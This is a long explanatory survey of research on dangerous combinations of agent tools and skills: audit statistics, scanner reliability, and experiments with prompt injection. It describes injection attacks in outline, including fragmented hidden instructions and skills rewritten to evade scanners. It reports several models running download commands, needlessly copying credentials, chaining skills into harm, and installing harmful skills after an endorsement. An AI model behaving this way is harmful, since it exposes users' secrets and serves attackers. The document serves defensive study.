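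Asking session 1 to write a short or neutral summary doesn't solve this, because the model that writes it has already read the stranger's instructions. For the same reason, Iyer and Babu never allow a tool that copies or summarises outside content to establish an authorising fact, though a user's confirmation or a system check may.

As with the saved forum notes, the split also fails if session 1 or an outsider can write to a folder or memory that session 2 reads.

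### What the restrictions cost

The form works only for answers its designer foresaw. If the advice in the thread is to install an older version of the program, session 1 can't report it. The host then has to offer a different form or show the thread to the user, who can decide what to ask of session 2. Somebody has to design a form for each kind of task, which makes sense for work that a company repeats every day but not for a single question about a crash.

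A similar problem arises when an agent needs another tool partway through a task. Suppose the configuration file contains an unfamiliar error code and the agent has to search the forum again, but session 2 doesn't have W. Session 2 could send a question to a new copy of session 1, but free text might contain private data from the file, so the host would need another form for messages in that direction. RACG can reveal a tool during a task, but only if the contracts describe the route that requires it. PRISM's router has to choose before the task begins, and Luo and colleagues expect more failures and more approval requests when users bring new kinds of task.

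In Tu and Tu's tests, the router asked for approval in 6.8% of sessions. That share is small, but each approval removes some of the certainty gained by leaving a tool out. Tu and Tu cite Anthropic's finding that users accepted about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But users in the habit of accepting prompts may also accept one that sends out passwords. Meta mentions the same risk and admits that the Rule of Two is a poor fit for agents that work in the background, where nobody is available to approve requests.

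## How common are dangerous combinations, and how many warnings are right?

Taking tools out of a session makes the agent less useful, and warnings take up the user's time. Whether an audit is worth these drawbacks depends on how often ordinary collections of tools contain a dangerous combination and how many of the warnings are right. The most useful evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who checked pairs of skills from a public registry and then had a person review a sample of the warnings.

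### Checking 211,575 pairs of skills

The registry was ClawHub, which offers skills for the agent OpenClaw. Wang and colleagues tried to download all 5,128 entries they could find and obtained 1,520. They logged only 286 of the failures. Most of those 286 came from faults in their own download program, but the 1,520 skills may still not be typical of the registry.

The SkillReact framework labels each skill with any of eight capabilities: reading files, writing files, connecting to outside addresses, accepting connections, reading environment variables, starting programs, using credentials and reading system information. It assigns the labels by searching the skill's instructions and code for fixed text patterns. A command that downloads a file counts as evidence that the skill connects to outside addresses, but so does the phrase "call an API" in the instructions.

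SkillReact then compares the labels with ten forbidden patterns. Of the 1,520 skills, 869 (57.2%) matched a pattern by themselves. The other 651 passed, which means only that none of them had every capability in any one pattern. They form

651 · 650 / 2 = 211,575 pairs

and in 47,075 of these pairs (22.25%) the capability union matched at least one pattern. Checking each skill alone against the same ten patterns would miss all 47,075.

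One pair can match several patterns, so SkillReact produced 78,878 pattern hits in total. The last column below gives the human review results.

| Pattern | Capabilities combined | Pairs flagged | Valid hits out of 20 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Read files, connect outside | 33,708 | 2 |
| Environment exfiltration | Read environment variables, connect outside | 17,808 | 5 |
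| Credential theft | Use credentials, connect outside | 13,568 | 5 |
| Lethal trifecta | Use credentials, read files, connect outside | 6,996 | 5 |
| System reconnaissance | Read system information, connect outside | 2,968 | 3 |
| Privilege escalation | Read environment variables, start programs | 1,176 | 9 |
| Persistent backdoor | Write files, start programs | 1,022 | 5 |
| Dropper | Connect outside, write files, start programs | 797 | 2 |
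| Lateral movement | Use credentials, connect outside, start programs | 779 | 2 |
| Reverse shell | Accept connections, start programs | 56 | 1 |

None of the patterns requires untrusted content, not even the one named after Willison's trifecta, because Wang and colleagues treat exposure to strangers' text as part of how an attack arrives, not as a capability of a skill. A flagged pair may therefore have the capabilities needed for data theft but give an outsider no way to start it.

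The number of flagged pairs also matters less if the host already has an unrestricted command line, because those pairs then add nothing to the session's combined capabilities.

### About one warning in five is right

For the review, Wang and colleagues drew 20 hits at random for each pattern. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, judged all 200 hits, and then a person who could see the models' verdicts reviewed every hit. A hit was valid if both skills really had the capabilities SkillReact had matched and the harm was plausible. It was false if, for example, SkillReact had labelled a skill as connecting to outside addresses only because its documentation mentioned doing so.

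The reviewer accepted 39 of the 200 hits. Because some patterns are much more common than others, Wang and colleagues weighted the results:

validity = Σ wₚ · vₚ

where wₚ is pattern p's share of all 78,878 hits and vₚ is the share of its 20 reviewed hits that were valid. This gives 18.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. Roughly four warnings in five were therefore wrong.

Because of the weighting, the result depends heavily on a few judgements. Data exfiltration accounts for 42.7% of all hits, and the reviewer accepted two of the 20 reviewed in that category. Accepting two more would have raised the overall rate to about 22.5%.

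The confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes by the reviewer. The two models agreed on 159 hits, and the reviewer upheld their verdict every time. Either the models were right in all 159 cases or the reviewer tended to go along with them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for a second reviewer, and for a review in which the reviewer decides before seeing the models' verdicts.

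If such a review confirmed the results, discarding the hits that both models rejected would be an easy way to reduce false warnings. Both models rejected 143 of the 200 hits, and none of those were valid. Of the 57 warnings left, 39 (68%) were valid. A malicious skill could still contain text meant to manipulate the models, though.

The 18.2% applies to hits, while a user wants to know about pairs. Wang and colleagues estimate the share of dangerous pairs by assuming that flagged pairs are valid as often as hits are:

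0.182 · 0.2225 ≈ 4.05%

The 4.05% estimate is about 8,567 pairs. The true share could be higher or lower, depending on how many different pairs the estimated 14,356 valid hits belong to. If each hit belonged to a different pair, 6.78% of all pairs would be dangerous. But some pairs probably have more than one valid hit. A pair that really has the capabilities for the lethal trifecta also has those for data exfiltration and credential theft, so it can account for three. With enough overlap, the share would fall below 4.05%.

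Nobody reviewed the 164,500 pairs that SkillReact did not flag. Wang and colleagues call the 22.25% an upper bound, but that holds only if the text patterns rarely miss a capability, which the review didn't test.

### Which labels produce the warnings

To see how reliable the labels were, Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label 50 of the skills independently. They measured its agreement with SkillReact by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

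κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Suppose two raters each decide that 25 of 50 skills can read files. By chance they would agree on half of the 50. If they agree on 30, κ is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

Agreement averaged 0.169 across SkillReact's eight labels, a level statisticians conventionally call "slight". The share of flagged pairs depends mostly on two of these labels. Removing the label for outside connections would cut the share from 22.25% to less than 2%. Removing the label for reading files instead would cut it to about 12.5%. Removing any one of the other six would change it by less than one percentage point.

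Wang and colleagues stress that the most important label, outside connections, is also the most reliable, with a κ of 0.50. But the next most important, reading files, had a κ of 0.03, hardly better than chance. That label contributes to every data-exfiltration hit, and those hits occur in 71.6% of the flagged pairs. The low agreement doesn't prove that SkillReact was at fault, because the model may have made mistakes too. But it is consistent with the review, in which only two of 20 data-exfiltration hits were valid. The first step toward reducing false warnings from a tool like this is to check whether the skills really read files.

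Part of the trouble is that a text search matches words regardless of what the sentence means. About 9% of SkillReact's evidence came from within 40 characters of a negating word, as in "no API keys needed".

### What a user with ten skills could expect

Suppose a user picks ten skills at random from the 651 that passed alone. They form 10 · 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so on average

45 · 0.2225 ≈ 10 warnings

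45 · 0.0405 ≈ 1.8 dangerous pairs

The user would have to read roughly ten warnings to find about two real risks. An eleventh skill would form ten new pairs and add about two more warnings, but the chance that any of the new pairs was dangerous would be at most 40%.

Users will differ widely around these averages, some with many dangerous pairs among their ten skills and others with none, because one skill that connects to outside addresses can form a dangerous pair with several others. Dividing the ten skills into five separate pairs gives a minimum for the chance of at least one warning or dangerous pair. The chance that at least one of the five gets a warning is 1 − (1 − 0.2225)⁵, or about 72%, and the chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − (1 − 0.0405)⁵, or about 19%. Counting the other 40 pairs can only raise these figures.

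Wang and colleagues propose a checker that runs whenever somebody installs a skill and takes less than a millisecond. It computes the union of all installed skills' capabilities and reports only the patterns that the new skill completes. As the set grew, the user would get at most ten pattern warnings instead of a separate warning for every pair. The checker can also list the pairs responsible for each warning.

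The checker also blocks the installation if the new pattern is rated critical, as credential theft is. This is more questionable because the reviewer rejected 15 of the 20 credential-theft hits, so most of these blocks would stop a user for no good reason. Until the labels improve, a warning with the evidence attached is easier to justify.

If someone chose ten skills from all 1,520, on average nearly six would match a pattern on their own, and the person would have to deal with those first.

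### Testing tools in a real host

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers and tried to confirm each capability by using the tool, rather than relying on a text search. They looked for the three capabilities in the lethal trifecta. Their names for the tools that supply them are external ingestion tools (like W), privacy access tools (like F) and network access tools (like M).

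A language model read the descriptions of all the tools on a server together and suggested labels. Three reviewers checked the suggestions and settled disagreements by majority vote. This left 5,666 tools with at least one suspected capability. The researchers then had Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, call each of these tools, using planted text and fake secrets where they could. The model and the three reviewers examined the logs.

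The tests confirmed a capability in 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of the total, spread over 370 servers (27.2%). These confirmed tools are a better guide to what an attacker could use than the 5,666 suspected tools. But the unconfirmed tools weren't necessarily false warnings, because some tools depend on outside services that the researchers couldn't control.

| Kind of tool | Confirmed tools |
|---|---|
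| External ingestion | 487 |
| Privacy access | 406 |
| Network access | 190 |
| More than one kind | 19 |
| All three kinds | 2 |

The rows above also include the 19 tools that fall under more than one kind. One of the two tools with all three capabilities runs commands, so an attacker can use it for any step of the theft.

Since only two of 12,230 tools could each carry out the whole theft alone, an attacker will nearly always need a combination. Choosing one tool of each kind gives 487 · 406 · 190, or about 37.6 million, possible combinations. That number doesn't show how many users are at risk, because nobody installs all 1,360 servers. A user who picked ten servers at random would have two or three with at least one confirmed tool, and those tools might all be of the same kind.

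The census also gives an idea of how much work careful labelling takes. Judged against the reviewers' decisions, 85.5% of the capabilities that the model suggested from descriptions were right, and it found 98.0% of those that existed. The reviewers could see the model's reasoning, so they may have been influenced in the same way as Wang and colleagues' reviewer. Checking the suggestions took 71 hours, or about 21 seconds per tool, and checking the test results took another 143 hours. A user with a dozen servers could manage this, but a registry would have to repeat the work as servers changed.

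Zhao and colleagues included only servers that a user can start with a single packaged command, which leaves out servers that run only on the internet.

### Where the 92% figure comes from

The most widely repeated figure about combinations comes from Pynt, which sells API security. VentureBeat put it in a headline, *MCP stacks have a 92% exploit probability*. In *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* (Yosef), Pynt's co-founder describes judging whether each of 281 popular MCP set-ups exposed a sensitive capability and whether it processed input from an untrusted source.

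Pynt reports that 72% of the servers it studied allowed sensitive operations such as writing to disk or running code, 13% accepted input that an attacker could control, and about 9% did both. It puts the risk at 36% with two servers, 52% with three and 92% with ten. According to *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Yosef estimated the growth in risk and didn't disclose his formula.

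A simple calculation reproduces the figures exactly. Suppose a user draws k servers at random. Let u be the share of servers that only accept untrusted input, s the share that only allow sensitive operations, and e the share that do neither. The set avoids the combination if no server has both properties and if the servers with one property all have the same one. The chance that the set does contain the combination is then

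P(k) = 1 − (u + e)ᵏ − (s + e)ᵏ + eᵏ

The result depends on whether Pynt's 72% and 13% include the servers that have both properties:

| Servers | Published figure | Both-property servers counted separately | Both-property servers included in the 72% and 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 52% | 33% |
| 5 | Over 71% | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 92% | 75% |

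The match at all five sizes strongly suggests that Yosef calculated the figures for larger sets rather than measuring them. It also suggests a mistake, because a server with both properties accepts untrusted input, so a reader would expect the 13% to include it. Either Pynt described its 72% and 13% misleadingly, or its figures for combinations are too high.

For large sets of k servers, the published figures are close to 1 − 0.78ᵏ, as if each server had a 22% chance of being dangerous by itself, although Pynt's figure for one server is 9%. Almost any ten servers include one that can do something sensitive, so whether a large set is dangerous depends mainly on whether any of its servers accepts outside text. If Pynt's 13% and 9% groups don't overlap, 13% + 9% = 22% of servers do.

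Even a correct calculation would give the chance that both properties are present, not the chance of an attack. Pynt (2025) blurred the two in a press release by saying that a single server carries a 9% "exploitation risk". The company did attack some real set-ups, and in one, an email containing a prompt injection led an agent to run code. These attacks show that such combinations can be dangerous, but not how often they lead to an attack.

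### Combinations inside one server

Other counts cover dangerous combinations within a single server, as in the GitHub attack. According to Help Net Security, the vendor Noma found that of the servers that could communicate externally, half also had untrusted input and access to sensitive data.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* reports figures from Reco, another vendor, which analysed 500 MCP servers. Half could run shell commands, more than eight in ten could read or write local files, and about three-quarters could make outbound connections. It also reports that 62% of "agents" combine all three abilities in one package. At most half of the servers could combine all three, so Reco must have used a different group or a looser definition for the 62% figure.

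A count from October 2026 uses simpler labels, which are better explained. Blanco (2026), in *1.384 herramientas MCP analizadas*, describes an analysis from a post on the developer site dev.to by a user called dishant_desle. The analysis used the open-source program AgentSploit to examine 28 servers written in Python.

The analysis sorted tools by their names and arguments. A "source" brings in outside content and has a name such as "fetch" or "search", or an argument such as a web address or file path. A "sink" has an effect and has a name such as "send" or "delete", or an argument such as "command" or "query". Of 1,384 tools, 239 were sources, 384 were sinks and 59 were both. Half of the servers, 14 of 28, offered at least one source and one sink. Three others contributed no tools because AgentSploit doesn't recognise the way they register them. Among the servers it could read, the share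 was 14 of 25.

These rules produce some doubtful results. A harmless lookup tool called "search" that takes a "query" would count as both a source and a sink. In the crash-report session, W and F would both be sources and M would be a sink. The rules have no label for private data, so the count can't distinguish a session that could leak passwords from one that could only forward a forum post. The 59 tools and 14 servers are candidates for review, and Blanco doesn't report checking how many were dangerous.

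The analysis did include a check of another kind of warning, from a text scanner that flagged nine tool descriptions as possible prompt injections. All nine were harmless. One, from a server for Google Workspace, had an instruction in capital letters for the model to call another tool first, but the developer was just explaining how to use the tool. Nine cases are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that honest developers sometimes use the language that such scanners flag.

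Scanners can disagree widely about whole servers too. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, cites a July 2026 study in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky. The researchers concluded that these signals were unreliable. Schipper runs a competing scanner, which puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. Warnings on nearly every server don't help a user choose between them. A session audit that took its labels from a scanner that flags nearly every server would find forbidden patterns almost everywhere.

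### Missing data

None of these counts reflects which servers or skills people install together. Wang and colleagues give every pair equal weight, but people choose tools for a purpose. The crash-report user, for example, needs three servers with different capabilities. Dangerous combinations will be more common than in random pairs if many users choose complementary tools like this, and less common if users mostly install several tools of one kind, such as different note-taking skills.

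Installation counts for single skills help only a little, because they don't show how many people have both skills in a pair. One skill for Apple's Notes app had 1,302 installations and forms the dropper pattern with 62 other skills for which ClawHub publishes statistics. The most popular of those 62 had 136 installations, and 49 had fewer than ten, so most of these flagged pairs exist on very few computers, if any.

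Security companies are better placed to fill this gap. Snyk's Agent Scan sends users' server configurations to Snyk, and Reco draws on anonymised records from large enterprises. Either company could publish how often each combination of capabilities occurs in real sessions without naming any customer.

The other gap is combinations of three or more skills. SkillReact's review covers only pairs, and its patterns can't reveal a danger that needs three skills, because each three-part pattern contains a two-part one. The lethal trifecta, for example, contains data exfiltration. Any three skills that together match a pattern therefore include a pair, or a single skill, that already matches one. The crash-report attack, by contrast, needs all three servers if untrusted content counts as a separate requirement.

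A pattern that also required untrusted content would flag fewer sets and avoid warnings about tools that no outsider can influence, but it would depend on three labels being right instead of two. In the review, nine of the 60 hits on three-part patterns were valid (15%), compared with 30 of the 140 hits on two-part patterns (21%). The samples are too small to establish a difference, and all the hits came from pairs of skills. To measure how often warnings about larger sets are valid, a reviewer would have to judge sets like W, F and M together, including whether a stranger can write anything the agent will read.

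## Does the combined set or the model decide what happens?

A correct warning means only that a session's tools could combine to do harm. People who favour auditing the combined set treat any reachable harm as a risk, because an attacker can keep trying until the model makes a mistake. Others argue that the outcome depends on the model, because it chooses every tool call. If one model refuses a harmful request that another carries out with the same tools, they say, the combined set is a poor predictor of harm, and a company would do better to focus on choosing and testing models.

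### The same request on different models

Wang and colleagues, who measured how often pairs of skills match a forbidden pattern, also tested whether models would act on one of these patterns. In the dropper pattern, an agent downloads, saves and runs a program. The researchers put the text of three matching pairs of skills in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a host gives the model). They gave the model tools for reading files and running commands, turned off all approval prompts, and explicitly asked it to download and run a program.

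Each model had nine trials with the same skills, tools and request. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the commands to download and run the program in all nine. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight and refused once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all nine times. The difference therefore came from the models. The researchers recorded the commands but did not check whether the download worked.

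However, a model that refuses in one test may comply in another. In an earlier batch, Wang and colleagues gave models short descriptions of capabilities instead of real skills. Sonnet 4.6 issued forbidden calls in 10 of 27 trials, and Haiku 4.5 did so in four.

### A control that varies the skills

Wang and colleagues then kept the dropper request fixed and changed only the skills in the system prompt. They used six models from other companies, with three runs each:

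| Skills in the prompt | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill from the suspect pair | 12 of 18 |
| The other skill from the suspect pair | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The suspect pair | 11 of 18 |

The models complied no more often with the suspect pair of skills than with an unrelated pair, and they complied most often with no skills at all. Wang and colleagues conclude that the explicit request and the model's disposition explain the results better than the choice of skills does. They don't assume this holds for Haiku 4.5, which wasn't in the control.

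This is good evidence against the idea that a dangerous pair of skills makes a model more willing to do harm. It is weak evidence about session audits, because neither experiment compared a session whose combined capabilities allowed the harm with one whose capabilities didn't. The six models had no tools in any condition, so "complied" means only that the model went along with the request in its reply. In the Claude trials, the command-line tool could already download and run a program without any skill.

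The request was also explicit, whereas a session audit is mainly meant to protect against prompt injection.

### Hidden instructions

Wang and colleagues tested hidden instructions in a separate batch of 27 trials. None led to a forbidden tool call, compared with 17 of the 54 trials in which the user made the request directly or indirectly. When the researchers put the instructions in a file, Haiku 4.5 ignored them in all nine trials and Sonnet 4.6 in all eight.

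These results are encouraging, but the samples are small. If an attack fails in all n independent trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, or about 11% for 27 trials. The results also depend on how the attacker words and places the instructions.

An attack's success depends heavily on its method. *Divide and Inject* (2026) reports an attack that splits hidden instructions into fragments across a long context, tested with email, GitHub and Slack. Of the two mid-2026 models in the paper, GPT-5.6-Luna resisted the attack in every test, while Muse-Glimmer-30B failed in 7.4% of email tests, 14.8% of GitHub tests and no Slack tests. A different attack, AdaLCPI, succeeded against Muse-Glimmer-30B 73.7% of the time. The gap was similar for the older GPT-5.1, against which the fragment attack succeeded at most 11.1% of the time in any setting and AdaLCPI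 succeeded 65.8% of the time. GPT-5.6-Luna's results against the fragment attack therefore don't show that it would resist other attacks.

A company also can't assume that a more capable model will be safer. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 runs that combined 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios. A substantial fraction of the attacks worked, greater capability didn't by itself make a model robust, and models rarely refused explicitly.

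### Leaks without an attacker

A model can also leak data when nobody is trying to trick it. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents 147 tasks and eight trusted MCP servers, including ones for files, databases, Git, a browser and the command line. They planted fake credentials in the workspace and searched the agents' later tool calls for the same strings.

In one task, the user asked the agent to update a database to match a team directory on an internal web page. The page also contained secret keys, and GPT-5.4 copied two of them into the database.

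Some tasks, such as copying a whole project, require the agent to copy credentials too. The researchers therefore based their main measure on tasks where the agent could have left them out, such as writing a report:

| Model | Runs with needless copying of credentials | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 77.8% |
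| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.5% | 71.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 41.3% | 92.2% |

(The completion rates also include the tasks that required copying.)

The route the data took made an even bigger difference. GPT-5.4 copied credentials needlessly in 66.7% of runs that moved information from the browser to local storage, but never when it moved information from one file to another. Li and colleagues suggest that web pages are harder because they mix credentials with other text, whereas a database query can leave out the column that contains them.

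The researchers also compared how well the route and the AI model predicted needless copying. Using both improved the fit of a statistical model, and the route alone gave 62.2% of that improvement, while the AI model alone gave 32.0%. These shares depend on which routes and AI models the researchers included, so another selection could reverse the order.

This weakens the claim that the model decides everything, but it doesn't show that the capability union predicts leaks. Every task had the same eight servers, so the union stayed the same while the task determined the route. To catch these leaks, an auditor would need a rule for credentials crossing from one system to another, because the leaks involve no hidden instructions and often no outside recipient. More people may be able to read a key once it is copied into a local database, even though no one has stolen it.

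Better instructions reduced the copying while the tools stayed the same. A general privacy reminder lowered GPT-5.4's rate of needless copying from 13.9% to 8.1%. Specific rules about what to redact lowered it to 1.4%, and detailed rules with examples to 0.3%, with no loss of completed tasks. Other models benefited less. On one set of tasks, which included some that required copying, the most detailed instructions cut the total rate from 24.3% to 1.9% for GPT-5.4, from 47.2% to 12.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 50.9% to 26.9% for MiniMax-M2.7.

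Li and colleagues also tried a guard that removes known credentials from a tool call before it runs. In 39 matched pairs of runs on the browser route with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the guard reduced copying from 79.5% to 51.3%. They withdrew an earlier claim that such a guard stopped all unsafe writes on four of the five models, because they found nothing that reproduced it.

The search for exact strings misses credentials that a model rewords or shortens. A language model reviewed 150 runs in which the search had found nothing and judged that 12 disclosed something about a credential, though none contained a complete one.

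### Skills that complement each other

The best evidence that the combined set matters comes from an experiment with harmless requests and different skills. In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose eight kinds of harm, such as stealing credentials or installing a backdoor. For each one, they selected 70 pairs of public skills in which the two skills together had all the necessary capabilities but neither did alone. One pair combined a skill that loads passwords and keys from a settings file with one that sends data to a web address.

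They compared these complementary pairs with random pairs and with pairs whose topics were related to the harm. The user made an ordinary request, such as listing which settings were missing from a file. The agent ran in a sandbox, and a trial counted as harmful only if the harm occurred there.

| How the researchers chose the pair | Harm with the original skills | Harm after an attacker rewrote both skills |
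|---|---|---|
| Complementary capabilities | 17.0% | 52.3% |
| Related topic | 7.1% | 14.1% |
| At random | 3.1% | 4.5% |

With the original skills, complementary pairs caused harm more than five times as often as random pairs. This supports looking at the whole set, but 83% of the complementary pairs did no harm, which supports the other side's complaint about warnings. The pairs differed in their instructions as well as their capabilities, so the instructions may explain part of the gap.

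The last column shows results after the attacker rewrote the skills using feedback from test runs. The changes added 42 tokens on average, and the skills were no longer honest. Most still passed as safe. SkillSafe, one of the scanners, accepted 93.8% of them, compared with 98.2% before the changes. The paper describes the attack's success with harmless requests as low, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 52.3%.

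Zhou and colleagues also tried requests that helped the agent connect the two skills without openly asking for harm. For example, the user might ask the agent to review a settings file and then run a connectivity check against an outside address. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 27.9% of the original complementary pairs then caused harm, and 73.8% did after the attacker rewrote both skills. On the older GPT-4o mini, the rates were 9.7% and 32.1%. The model, the skills and the wording of the request all affected the outcome.

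*OpenSkillRisk* (2026) gives some support to the other side. It compared agents on the same tasks with and without a risky skill. Without the skill, agents could still do some unsafe things with the host's own tools, and did, such as printing sensitive files or running live checks that the task didn't need.

### Splitting the risk of a path

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, offer a way to combine the two views. They define the risk of a path π, meaning a sequence of skills, as

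r(π, h) = a(π, h) · q(π, h)

where h is the context, a is the chance that the agent takes the path, and q is the chance that the path leads to harm once the agent has taken it. If an agent takes a path in 40% of sessions and half of those end in harm, the risk is 0.4 · 0.5 = 20%.

In the crash-report session, the user's own request leads the agent to use W, then F, then M, so a is close to 1 even without an attack. The risk depends mostly on q, the chance that the stranger's reply changes which file F opens and where M sends it. If the host limits M to the colleague's address, the passwords can't reach the stranger by this path, and q is 0 for every model.

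An audit of the capability union can therefore show whether a known path could lead to harm, but the likelihood of that harm depends on the model, the request and the context. When a company changes models, the audit's result stays the same, but the likelihood has to be measured again. During their study, Wang and colleagues had to repeat the trials with a newer version of Opus because the one they had tested in April was retired.

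To test the idea, Xie and colleagues built 150 cases with two skills each. The first skill could only find a target, such as a device, and the second could change it. A trial counted as harmful only if the second skill acted on the target the first had found. Some requests were neutral, describing a task without an instruction to chain the skills, and others were explicit instructions to use both.

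| Model | Harm with neutral requests | Harm with explicit requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.5% | 26.9% |
| GLM-5 | 26.4% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 47.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 74.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 91.5% | 92.5% |

With only one of the two skills, the average rate of harm was 1.4% or less, but this comparison shows less than it seems to because the definition of harm requires both skills. The differences between models are more informative. With the same skills and neutral requests, harm occurred in none of the Opus 4.5 trials and in more than nine out of ten DeepSeek-V4 trials.

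Xie and colleagues don't measure a and q separately, but their figures allow a rough estimate of a. If an explicit request makes the agent certain to take the path and doesn't otherwise change the risk, then a is the neutral rate divided by the explicit rate. The averages give 33.6 / 35.9, or about 0.94, so most agents that would take the path when told to would also take it unprompted. The estimate is rough because a model can refuse even an explicit request to use both skills.

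Opus 4.5 was much less careful in another part of the study, where the agent had to decide whether to install a harmful skill. Without an endorsement, it installed the skill in none of 401 trials. When a security-review skill had endorsed the installation first, Opus 4.5 installed it in all 401 trials, and Opus 4.6 did so in 101 of 401. Across five models, the average installation rate rose from 1.1% without the endorsement to 83.9% with it.

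This is a problem for both sides. A model that acts cautiously on one path may act recklessly on another, so "the model decides" is true but doesn't help predict what it will decide. The agent could install software with or without the endorsement, so an audit of the capability union alone would give both conditions the same verdict. To tell them apart, the auditor would have to treat a skill's endorsement as a possible influence on later decisions.

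The third part of the study provides weaker evidence about combinations. Ten models approved 15.7% of risky requests when the context was unrelated and 27.0% when it contained relevant background. That background did not come from another skill, so the increase shows the effect of context, not of combining skills. In 52 of the 118 cases, the researchers could also test plain findings from another skill. In those cases, the models approved 18.4% of requests with the findings and 35.1% with relevant background.

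### An experiment that would decide the matter

None of these studies changes only the capability union while keeping the model, task and hidden instructions the same. Three papers from August and October 2026 contain useful parts of such an experiment.

*CoSA* (2026) describes 60 tasks that vary the available skills while keeping the request, starting data, model, host's own tools and permissions the same. But each request names the skills or steps needed for the suspected danger, so these tasks can't show how often an agent would use those skills or take those steps unprompted. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) keeps the task, plan and model fixed and gives the agent one, three or five capabilities. The attacker's text is in the tool descriptions, and the scoring counts only calls that the host carries out.

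An experiment should also confirm that a suspected path works. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) found that matching skills by risk labels produced 829,462 links among 1,062 popular skills, but an agent couldn't use most of those links. The labels didn't show whether the agent could see the first skill's output or choose the second skill's input. Some warnings may therefore never lead to harm because the labels are crude, rather than because the model is careful.

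For the crash-report session, the researchers could use the same request and the same forum thread, with the stranger's reply in it, in four versions:

| Version | What F can open | Whom M can message | Can the passwords reach the stranger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Any file | Anyone | Yes |
| Limited sending | Any file | The colleague | No |
| Limited reading | The project folder, which contains no secrets | Anyone | No |
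| No messaging tool | Any file | M is absent | No |

In the first three versions, the tools would have the same names and descriptions, so the model couldn't tell which limits applied until it made a call. The fourth version would show whether the presence of M makes the model more likely to open the password file. The agent couldn't message the colleague in that version, so the researchers would compare only its attempts to read the file, not whether it completed the task.

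They would first openly instruct the agent to carry out the theft in the unrestricted version, to check that the path works. Then they would run every version on several current models, with the stranger's reply and with a harmless reply, and record attempted and successful thefts separately. They would also need several variants of the hidden instructions, including some tuned to each model, because one attack can fail where another succeeds.

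The theft should fail in all three restricted versions. If it succeeded in any, the auditor would have missed a capability or a rule. The main result would be the success rate in the unrestricted version. If even tuned attacks almost never worked on any current model, the restrictions would inconvenience users for little benefit, and sceptics of auditing would be largely right. If the attacks often worked on some models, the restrictions would prevent real thefts, and the difference between models would show how much a company could gain by changing models instead.

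Such an experiment would have to be much larger than Wang and colleagues' batch of 27. Even 300 failed attacks in a row would rule out only success rates above about 1%. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.
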